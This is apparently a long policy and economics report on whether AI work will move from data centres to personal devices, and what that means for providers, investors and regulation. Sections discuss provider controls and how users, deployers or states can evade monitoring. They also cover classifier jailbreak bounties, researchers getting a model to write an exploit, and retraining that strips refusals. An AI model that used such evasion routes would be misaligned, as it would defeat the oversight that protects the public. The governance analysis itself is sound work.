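The share of inference computing that simpler requests use depends on how much people use agents. Epoch AI calculated that if the world's GB200 and GB300 chips all ran Kimi K2.6, they could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. This fell to 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, about the average for coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Each token an agent writes therefore takes 3.3 to 40 times as much capacity as a token in a shorter exchange.

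These ratios give a rough estimate of how much computing could move. If agents write a share *a* of all output tokens, and each of those tokens takes *k* times as much capacity as a token in a shorter request, the shorter requests use (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *ak*) of inference computing. Because *a* is uncertain, the table shows results for three values.

| Share of output written by agents | Computing used by shorter requests, if agents' prompts are 25,000 tokens | The same, if they are 128,000 tokens |
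|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 18% |
| 30% | 41% | 6% |
| 50% | 23% | 2% |

If inference takes half of AI computing and every shorter request moves to users' devices, data centres would lose between 1% and 36% of their work. At 84% annual growth, they would make up the largest loss in about nine months. The real losses would be smaller, because an ordinary laptop can handle only about 50–60% of single questions, and a phone fewer. The assumed 80% of inference computing moving to devices looks too high unless agents remain a small part of AI use.

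Epoch AI's ratios may exaggerate how much computing agents need. Epoch AI treated each request as separate, but a provider can store the results of an agent's earlier steps instead of rereading the whole prompt. Chips are also improving fastest at handling agent requests. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for these requests had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. But the calculation also uses the same large model for everything. Providers can serve simple chat with a smaller one, so chat may take even less of their computing than the table suggests.

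Chip counts provide another check on the upper limit. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading AI developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s in use at the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million were probably in operation worldwide. If all five spent half their computing on inference, as OpenAI did, their inference took between a fifth and a quarter of the world's AI computing. Losing 73% of that inference would displace less than a fifth of the total. This leaves out smaller companies' chatbots and copies of the leading models that cloud companies run themselves, but it suggests that chat is a smaller part of the data-centre business than its prominence might lead people to expect.

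### Klement's case that the hyperscalers are overbuilding

In August 2026, Klement expected small models to take over 70–80% of the tasks that large ones would otherwise do, leaving the hyperscalers without the revenue growth to justify their spending. He thinks Nvidia would then have to sell cheaper desktop chips in place of its best ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell small models at thin margins against Chinese competitors and IBM. He concedes that small models still fail at more than half of agent tasks and that the versions for phones are much worse than those for desktops.

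This concession weakens his case more than he allows, because 70–80% of tasks may account for only a small share of the computing. He also expects local answers to be cheaper because small devices do more per watt, but a server that batches requests uses less energy per answer.

His other argument does not depend on phones. *Data-center reality check could slam brakes on AI earnings boom* (Klement, 2026) compares Jensen Huang's estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre could soon cost $80–100 billion to build with an estimate that such a centre earns $10–12 billion a year. Recovering the cost would take eight to ten years, even before operating expenses. Google spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years.

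That worrying comparison sets a future cost against present revenue. In May, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the cost of a typical one-gigawatt centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At Klement's revenue figures, such a centre would pay for itself in about four years, well within the life of its servers. The more expensive future centres will contain better chips, which produce more tokens from the same electricity. Whether those centres also earn more depends on how the price of tokens changes.

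That price is falling quickly. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the fall to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

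Klement is therefore right that many businesses will accept a model that is good enough, but they mostly use one in the cloud. Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models, and Kharazian said companies were turning to cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider that moves a customer to a smaller model keeps the customer but earns less per token.

Cheap cloud tokens also reduce the incentive to buy a computer for local AI. The electricity for a thousand answers on the Stanford team's Mac cost 84 cents. At Ramp's average price, that would buy more than 1.2 million cloud tokens, or about 1,200 per answer to cover both the prompt and the response. Businesses may still prefer a local model for privacy, but many would save little money by using one.

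### Whether cheaper AI fills the data centres

Falling prices can increase total spending if they lead people to use enough more, which economists call a rebound effect. After a 41% fall in price, usage has to grow 1.7-fold to keep revenue the same. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, usage would grow 1.7-fold in less than three months.

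The longer-term comparison is closer. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. These estimates vary widely by task. One study cited in *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. Customers also spend some of the savings on better models and longer tasks, so a 13-fold fall in the price of existing abilities does not mean a 13-fold fall in the price they pay per token.

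The rebound is not automatic, however. The top 1% of spenders on Ramp's platform, who supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by almost 10% in August. By the summer, companies that had encouraged staff in the spring to use as many tokens as possible were steering them towards cheaper models. The heaviest users had evidently reached a limit to what they would pay, although this is only one month of data and the cloud companies' October results were strong.

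People may use a free model on their phones far more than they ever used a chatbot, but the extra work stays on the phone, whereas any extra use prompted by a price cut in the cloud runs in data centres. Data centres benefit only if other customers want the capacity that phones free up. There was probably enough demand for this in May 2026. Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to meet it was growing 3.4-fold, and rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Chips can become more expensive to rent while tokens become cheaper, because better software lets each chip produce more tokens.

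Epoch AI's estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and it called them highly uncertain. It is also hard to tell how much of the demand comes from customers who pay out of their own income. Klement cites a Bank for International Settlements analysis of circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases. The bank traced more than half of the hyperscalers' 2025 revenue, and almost all of the chip makers', to such arrangements. The hyperscalers' share seems very high for companies that also sell advertising and groceries, but if the true share is even half that, their order books overstate demand from outside customers.

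Klement may therefore be right that the hyperscalers are building too much, but the evidence for this is in their costs, their financing and the price of tokens. Local AI would worsen an existing surplus, but it would probably not create one by itself while demand for agents is growing this fast.

### Why AI shares fell in November

On 5 November 2026, Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported during trading that the Nasdaq 100 was heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion in market value. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. They also worried about local opposition, higher interest rates and the returns on AI spending. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

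AI shares fell again around the world on 20 November. A Dow Jones report carried by Morningstar listed financing costs, excessive spending and possible legislation among investors' fears. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies was also concerned that Nvidia would stop financing the young cloud companies that buy its chips, but he saw no compelling evidence so far that the spending boom had peaked.

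Neither report listed on-device AI among the reasons. The closest was a Bloomberg story that Apple was developing an autonomous AI agent, which added to the pressure on Anthropic's newly listed shares. The Dow Jones report treated Apple's agent as a competitor to Anthropic's models but did not discuss where it would run. Apple's current agent features rely on servers, so a new agent could easily add to demand for data centres.

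Share prices do not suggest a bet on personal devices either. Shares in AMD, which makes PC processors, fell 15% on 5 November. On 20 November, Intel was down 4.5% before the US market opened, and Samsung had fallen 7%. Investors who expected PCs and phones to take over AI work would have had a reason to buy shares in the companies that make chips for them. All three companies also sell to data centres, so worry about local AI could have contributed to the falls, but the falls are not evidence of it.

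### Who loses if demand falls short

Chip makers are exposed to any slowdown because their sales depend on how much capacity their customers add. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing and expects to need 184 next year, so it orders 84. If 12% of the work moves to phones, it will need only 162 and will order 62, a cut of 26%. If 48% moves, it will need 96, fewer than it already has, and can order nothing. Replacing old chips would offset some of the lost sales, but a shift that delays data-centre growth by just a year could still eliminate most of a year's sales. Nvidia has the most to lose because, according to Epoch AI, its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power.

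The hyperscalers have more room to adjust. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that when AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% while Alphabet's, Microsoft's and Meta's rose. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that these companies could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had. Google's long-term commitments would make stopping harder, but the hyperscalers have other businesses to cover their costs and can use spare chips for their own products.

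Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, known as neoclouds, have no such cushion. CoreWeave and others have borrowed to build data centres, sometimes before finding tenants. Roytburg reported Morgan Stanley's warning that up to $300 billion of bonds financing such projects could be vulnerable if token prices fall. By 5 November, shares in CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius had lost at least half their value in a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt had reached a record.

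Delay is especially dangerous for a borrower. Thirteen months is 18% of a server's six-year life, and interest is due throughout. A neocloud whose tenants arrive that late will also be renting out older chips than its competitors. Such a delay might cause Amazon a few disappointing quarters, but it could make a neocloud default. The neocloud's creditors could then sell the chips or rent them out cheaply, which would push down prices for everyone else. Wood expects a similar effect if Nvidia withdraws its support for such companies.

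Utilities and their suppliers face a slower version of the problem. On 5 November, shares in GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell about 6%, and those of the electricity producer Constellation Energy fell 3%. Power stations last for decades, so a year's delay matters little if the demand eventually comes. A long plateau in demand would be worse. If regulators let utilities pass the cost on, households and other businesses may pay for power lines and plants that data centres do not use.

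The risk to AI developers depends on what they sell. OpenAI serves about a billion people, many of whom ask simple questions that a phone may soon answer for free. Anthropic depends more on coding and agents, which are less likely to move onto devices, but it has committed to spend $900.9 billion. About half of that falls due within five years, an average of roughly $90 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

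## Rules on AI use that depend on a server

If agents and other demanding work stay in data centres, most AI computation will keep running on companies' servers. Those companies can check who their customers are, look for misuse and cut people off, and governments can order them to do so. These controls don't cover a model running on someone's own laptop, and the few people who would do serious harm have the most reason to use one.

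### What an operator can do, and what it needs

Identity checks tie requests to a person or organisation. Anthropic asks organisations that want its models' fuller cybersecurity abilities to describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. Anthropic says individual applicants must have a government-issued photo ID ready. Anyone using a laptop can use a model that runs on it without such a check.

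In misuse monitoring, software inspects requests and replies. Inspecting them one at a time is not enough, because someone planning an attack can split a request for help into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this as the reason for storing requests to its strongest models for at least 30 days. Stored requests also serve as incident records, which investigators can use to work out who did what. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the main providers' controls, found that in May 2026 OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google kept its standard ones for 90 days.

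When a provider finds misuse, it can slow, suspend or close the account. Providers also limit how often every customer can send requests. Anthropic allowed developers 50 requests a minute on its lowest tier and 4,000 on its highest standard tier. Nobody sets such a limit on a private device, though slow hardware also restricts output. An iPhone that generates 24 tokens a second can produce at most about 2 million a day, or 2,000 answers of 1,000 tokens.

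An operator can also give different customers different levels of access to the same model, fix a fault for everyone by changing its own servers, or shut the model down.

| Power | What the operator needs | Closed model on a device | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Proof of who holds the account | The maker may know who owns the device, but not who is asking | None |
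| Misuse monitoring | The content of requests, over time | Only if the device inspects requests or reports them | Only if the user installs it |
| Incident records | Stored requests and replies | On the device, if anywhere | Whatever the user keeps |
| Account suspension | Control of the connection to the model | The maker can disable the model when the device is online | None |
| Graded access | Control over each customer's filters | The maker can unlock abilities device by device | Everyone has all the abilities |
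| Quick correction | Control of the copy in use | The next update, if the owner installs it | A new version, while old copies survive |
| Shutdown | Control of the copy in use | An update, except on devices that stay offline | Impossible |

A phone maker can still correct or withdraw the AI model built into its phones, but more slowly than a cloud provider can, and without seeing how people misuse it. The company may learn of a fault only when someone reports it. If someone copies a closed model's parameters off a device and shares them, that model becomes as hard to recall as an open-weight one.

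### Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check whether each request to Fable concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model by training another on its answers. If a classifier flags the request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos users got the model without the cybersecurity filters.

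Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, none found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden abilities. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone from both models, including Fable, which it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable a greeting every minute, and he recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm, less than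 five hours after the order (Willison, 2026).

The operator was able to shut the model down, but its identity checks did not work. An operator can limit an order to the users it targets only if it already knows who they are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

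The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic later changed Fable's biology safeguards, which substantially reduced false alarms, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Neither change required users to install anything.

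Anthropic also found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in showing that its product was no worse than others. But shutting down a server protects people only from what other available models cannot do. If the finding is right, the order took Fable away from everyone but left other models able to write the exploit, including one that nobody could switch off.

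The two-tier arrangement has continued. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in the company's security product. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research by agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. Graded access therefore reduces performance very little for ordinary customers doing that kind of work.

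None of this would work on personal devices if the parameters were public. Fable is trained to decline dangerous requests, which gives some protection. But much of the difference between Fable and Mythos is software on the server, so publishing Fable's parameters would amount to publishing Mythos.

### What the companies that rent out computers can do

Many AI developers rent their hardware, so the owner of the data centre is another company that could enforce rules. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that such compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks already keep records and check identities to prevent money laundering. They describe four roles:

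- Securer: protecting models and data from theft or attack.
- Record keeper: keeping high-level information on who uses how much computing.
- Verifier: checking customers' identities and what they claim about their work.
- Enforcer: limiting or refusing computing to customers who break the rules.

Much of this needs no access to a customer's data. Heim and colleagues think a provider could use the billing records and basic technical data about its chips that it already has to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much computation a customer has used. It would need to see the customer's code and data to confirm which data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which processes data inside sealed hardware, will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything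 else.

The proposal loses little if everyday AI moves to phones, because it targets customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more and excludes services that offer ready-made models. It could help with open-weight models on rented servers. A company that serves such a model to a million people needs a lot of hardware, and the hardware's owner can identify the company and cut it off. But the owner would not know what those people were asking, and someone who rents a single chip for an afternoon would be too small a customer to attract attention.

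Heim and colleagues used President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as their case study. The order called for compute providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. It has since been revoked, so the scheme has lost its main legal basis in the US. Heim and colleagues also warned that AI work would move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments took part. Moving the work to a home computer is even easier if the model is small enough to run on one.

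### Twenty mechanisms and how ready they are

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examined controls that act each time someone uses a model. His September 2026 taxonomy has six mechanisms for monitoring, seven for verification (proving that the monitoring is truthful) and seven for enforcement. He rated each mechanism based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already offered.

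| Rating | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting tokens, tracing accounts, filtering output, limiting speed, switching a model off |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proving that a model ran inside sealed hardware |
| Needs five to ten years of research | 2 | A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

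The ratings are one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. "Deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. Ansari also judged whether the mechanisms would withstand resistance from people with different roles and resources. The table shows how many of the 20 he considered adequate against each group.

| Who is trying to evade control | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability, such as a state |
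|---|---|---|---|
| A user of the service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| The deployer, who runs the service | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Users are easier to control than deployers because the deployer runs the controls. A state can avoid nearly all the mechanisms by running models on its own hardware, away from the provider's filters, logs and limits, and so can someone with an open-weight model and a gaming PC. Ansari's ratings apply to commercial services, and he accepts that a model on a consumer machine with no network supervision has no shared monitoring. A user can therefore avoid these controls by downloading any model that fits on a home computer, whereas avoiding them with a frontier model takes the resources of a state.

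Ansari cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that further training can also disable the refusals a developer has built into a model. If a provider hosts the retrained model, it can still run a separate filter, enforce speed limits and close accounts, but no provider applies these controls when the model runs on a user's own device.

Some governments would lose more than others. Ansari notes that much of the world has little influence over training, because the data centres are elsewhere, and can govern AI mainly where people use it. The phones are in these countries, but if the phones no longer rely on a server, regulators would have no service provider to instruct and would have to deal with Apple, Google or the phone's owner.

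### Servers that cannot look, and phones that can refuse

Running AI in a data centre does not guarantee that its use can be monitored. Apple cannot read the requests that its Private Cloud Compute servers handle, though it could in principle add a filter that blocks dangerous requests without reporting them to anyone. The servers keep nothing after handling a request, so Apple could not compare a person's requests over several weeks or give investigators a record of them.

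Business customers are pushing other providers in a similar direction. Many want zero data retention, under which the provider deletes requests once it has answered them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule made its best models hard for regulated firms to use, so in September 2026 it announced a compromise with more than 100 of them. Under this compromise, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses the records for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends warnings to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff.

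According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Private Safety Processing would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the requests or replies. Anthropic's design sends warnings to the customer instead. This should help a bank catch a thief who has stolen an employee's login, but a firm set up to commit fraud would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic's real-time classifiers offer some protection against such a firm, because they apply even to customers with zero data retention.

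Sealed hardware might also let a regulator enforce some rules without reading users' requests. If a server can prove which software it is running, an inspector can confirm that the software includes the required filter. This would protect privacy better than storing requests, but it would miss misuse that the filter cannot recognise in a single exchange.

On a phone, the operating system can restrict a model that nobody monitors. It can stop an open-weight model from reading the owner's contacts and sending them all a fraudulent message, but it cannot stop the model from explaining how to write one. Operating-system limits therefore work better against harmful actions than against harmful information. They are weaker on PCs, which restrict programs less than phones do.

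### What could replace the server

Developers can build safeguards into the model itself. These work reasonably well for a closed model on a locked phone, because the owner can't easily retrain the model. The phone maker can also add a separate filter, but this uses memory. A filter with 1 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 0.5 GB, a sixth of what an 8 GB phone might have available for parameters. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that people can often remove the safeguards from open-weight models with very little computing.

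App stores could require such safeguards in any app that contains a model. Apple and Google already review apps and can remove them, and most people would never look for apps anywhere else. The requirement would cover a popular "companion" app whose model runs on the phone, but not models that people download to a PC or Android apps they install from outside the official store. It would also give the two companies more power over which models compete with their own.

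Product liability makes a company pay when a defective product injures someone, which gives it a reason to find faults even if no regulator is checking. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control, so a phone maker would have a financial reason to fix a built-in model. But the directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside commercial activity, and a lawsuit is of little use against an anonymous person who retrained a model and posted it online.

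Ball, who was a fellow at the Mercatus Center when he wrote the paper, thinks that US developers should not be liable for what customers do with their models. He argues that phone companies do not compensate victims of telephone fraud, and that a general-purpose model can be misused in even more ways than a telephone. He also considers lawsuits inefficient because only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. He proposes that developers volunteer for inspection by government-supervised private bodies in exchange for protection from such lawsuits. He expects frontier developers to monitor usage, among other safeguards, but concedes that this is often infeasible with open weights. His scheme would therefore work best for companies that run their own servers.

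For businesses, the most promising substitute for rules that depend on a server is a duty on whoever operates the model. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is the operator, and a regulator can require it to keep records, test the model and answer for mistakes. Anthropic's arrangement with the banks shows that large firms are willing to hold such records and review the warnings themselves. Ball cautions that rules of this kind can burden ordinary firms with too much paperwork, and would prefer regulators to set measurable standards.

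Duties on deployers, such as keeping records, do little to stop criminals who run AI at home, because they will not comply. Courts can still punish fraud or hacking after the event, whatever tool the offender used. Ball expects this to remain the main way of policing illegal uses of AI, but he doubts it is enough. If an AI agent can commit 10,000 frauds in a day, investigating them one by one will overwhelm the police, whereas a change by the model's developer might prevent most of them.

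### The case for leaving local use unmonitored

People tell AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and try out opinions they may never express to anyone else. Ansari argues that a system for inspecting these requests is more like surveillance of communications than like financial reporting. Ansari also argues that it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow as much inspection as effective enforcement needs. Some users also owe confidentiality to others. The companies Anthropic consulted mentioned privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. A lawyer who uses a local model does not have to work out who else might read a client's file.

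Records kept for safety can also serve other purposes. The consultancy Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that Anthropic's mandatory data retention brought "safety monitoring" close to "potential government visibility". Anthropic has promised to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, log every time staff view it, and use it only for safety. But it must still obey valid legal orders, and stored requests are a target for thieves. Ball raises a similar objection to monitoring inside chips, which he says would at the very least be a government-mandated security vulnerability. He recalls that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through the access the law requires for police wiretaps.

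The free-expression argument is that people censor themselves when they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013, although reading those articles was legal. People may similarly avoid asking a monitored model about extremism, drugs or abortion, even if they are writing a school essay or worried about a relative. American law gives private reading at home unusual protection. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home, though it later allowed states to ban the possession of child sexual abuse images. Courts have yet to decide how far this reasoning extends to a model that writes new text on request, but a private conversation with one has much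 in common with reading and note-taking.

Control of the server also makes it possible to change or withdraw a model without users' consent. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research at launch, and dropped the policy after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Customers could not inspect the servers. Two days later the government's order removed the model from people who had done nothing wrong, and when it returned, its filters blocked more legitimate programming. The owner of an open-weight model can test it, keep it unchanged and go on using it even if a government or company objects. That independence may matter more to a dissident or a journalist than having the best model.

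There are strong reasons not to monitor ordinary local use. Inspecting requests on every phone would intrude on billions of people, and anyone determined to avoid it could run an open-weight model on a PC. It would also achieve little at present, since phone models are still far weaker than frontier models.

The argument gets weaker as local models become more dangerous, because the people harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered virus have not agreed to bear the risk. Punishing offenders afterwards is an adequate response to many frauds but not to an epidemic. Pateder expects models equal to Mythos to be widespread by 2029, and some would then run on hardware that nobody supervises. Until then, control over the servers gives organisations with access to Mythos time to find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers have anything comparable at home. Anthropic's filters keep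 most other people from using the same abilities in the meantime. This head start helps only if the repairs reach the hospitals, power companies and small businesses that run the software.

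## Rules on training, model release and chips

Every model that runs without oversight on a home computer first had to be trained, and training a frontier model still takes a large data centre. Governments can therefore regulate training, model release and the sale of chips. Policy that works through chips and data centres is called compute governance. It is useful when a dangerous ability first appears in a model, but much less so once the model's parameters are on the internet.

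### Why large training runs are hard to hide

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 94 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second. This assumes that training achieves about 30% of that speed, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues do in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Finishing in 90 days would require about 43,000 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 30 megawatts. Renting them at the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues used would cost over $500 million. An iPhone 16 Pro, at the speed Tummalapalli and colleagues measured, would need 1.8 million years for the same run.

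Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, give four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than the other ingredients of AI:

- Detectable: a frontier cluster fills a building as large as several football fields and needs permits, cooling and a big power connection. Only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023.
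- Excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm.
- Quantifiable: an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Made by few firms: one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces, and Nvidia designs most of the chips.

A finished model is much harder to control. Anyone can copy it, and each copy needs so little hardware to run that a regulator could not find them all. A single copy can also do disproportionate harm, for example if someone uses it to design a pathogen and shares the design. For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues think rules on AI use are necessary but cannot prevent the worst harms unless governments also regulate AI development.

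One recommendation to governments is to leave consumer chips alone. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules limited to these chips need not affect people's phones and laptops, whereas rules covering every chip would expose a great deal of people's private lives. Exempting consumer chips would also do little to weaken the rules, because training needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, which phones lack.

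The distinction between consumer and industrial hardware may not last. Sastry and colleagues accept that someone might one day train a powerful model on many linked gaming cards, and that governments would then need other tools. Ball points out that people can already train modest models on computers scattered around the world. His example, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the run described above. The computers used to train it contained data-centre chips.

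### The thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test it, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set a lower threshold for general-purpose models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, images or video. This brings lighter duties, such as technical documentation.

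California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, also used 10²⁶. The California act places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

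The Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for these models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to frontier models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Distillation is a hard test for all these thresholds, because a small model can learn much of what a large one knows without repeating the large one's training. A common estimate of training computation is

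*operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Suppose a large "teacher" model and two small "students" each train on 36 trillion tokens, about the amount Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models.

| Model | Active parameters | Operations | Above 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | Above 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher in a data centre | 500 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
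| Student on a gaming card | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Student on a phone | 4 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |

The EU also counts the computation used to generate training data. If the teacher generated a trillion tokens for training the students, that would add 10²⁴ operations to each student's total, and both would stay below the systemic-risk threshold. Later rounds of training count too. The gaming-card model would cross the EU threshold if those rounds took about as much computation as the first, but the phone model's later rounds would have to be roughly ten times as large as its first. Models that fit on phones will therefore usually stay below the threshold, even if they were trained on the output of a model far above it.

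Lawmakers could close this gap by adding the computation used to train the teacher to the student's total, but this would often give absurd results. Apple distilled its phone models from Gemini, so a model that proofreads emails might count as a systemic risk. Developers who trained a student on answers from someone else's closed model also wouldn't know how much computation to add.

Testing what the student model can do makes more sense. EU law allows this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities or reach. In California, the threshold is part of the legal definition of a frontier model, so a model below it stays outside the law until the legislature changes the definition.

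The gap matters less when one company makes both the teacher and the student, because the company has to assess the teacher, and a dangerous ability should show up there before the student exists. The gap matters more when the student comes from a company that neither law covers, or from someone who modifies a published model. Gomes notes that in the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines set that threshold at about a third of the computation used to train the original model, far more than most people would ever use.

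### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Sastry and colleagues predicted in 2024 that better algorithms and cheaper chips would gradually weaken their own approach. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months, and fewer than 10²³ in just under four years. By then a developer could produce it without reaching any of the thresholds in the table.

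As long as bigger training runs produce better models, though, the first model with a new ability will come from a large cluster. A threshold can identify that model and its developer, but it will miss the cheaper imitations that follow. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

Ball worries about the opposite error, that as budgets grow, a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary models, including those of small firms that can't afford to comply. His concern is compatible with that of Sastry and colleagues, because a fixed threshold can burden harmless newcomers and also miss a dangerous copy of last year's best model.

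Some specialised models never needed much computation to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations. Biden's order accordingly set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

A developer can also compensate for less training by letting the model do more work on each answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ training operations might require only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. None of the thresholds he examined covers inference. But personal devices are bad at this kind of work, and some phone models can take 19 minutes to answer one hard question. The loophole is more useful to someone with a gaming PC that can run all night, and most useful to someone renting a server.

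Ball would regulate companies instead of models. A frontier company would be accountable for everything it develops, including the small models it distils for phones, and for its security and internal use of AI. This approach handles distillation within one company better than any threshold, but it doesn't cover outsiders who copy that company's work.

### Export controls

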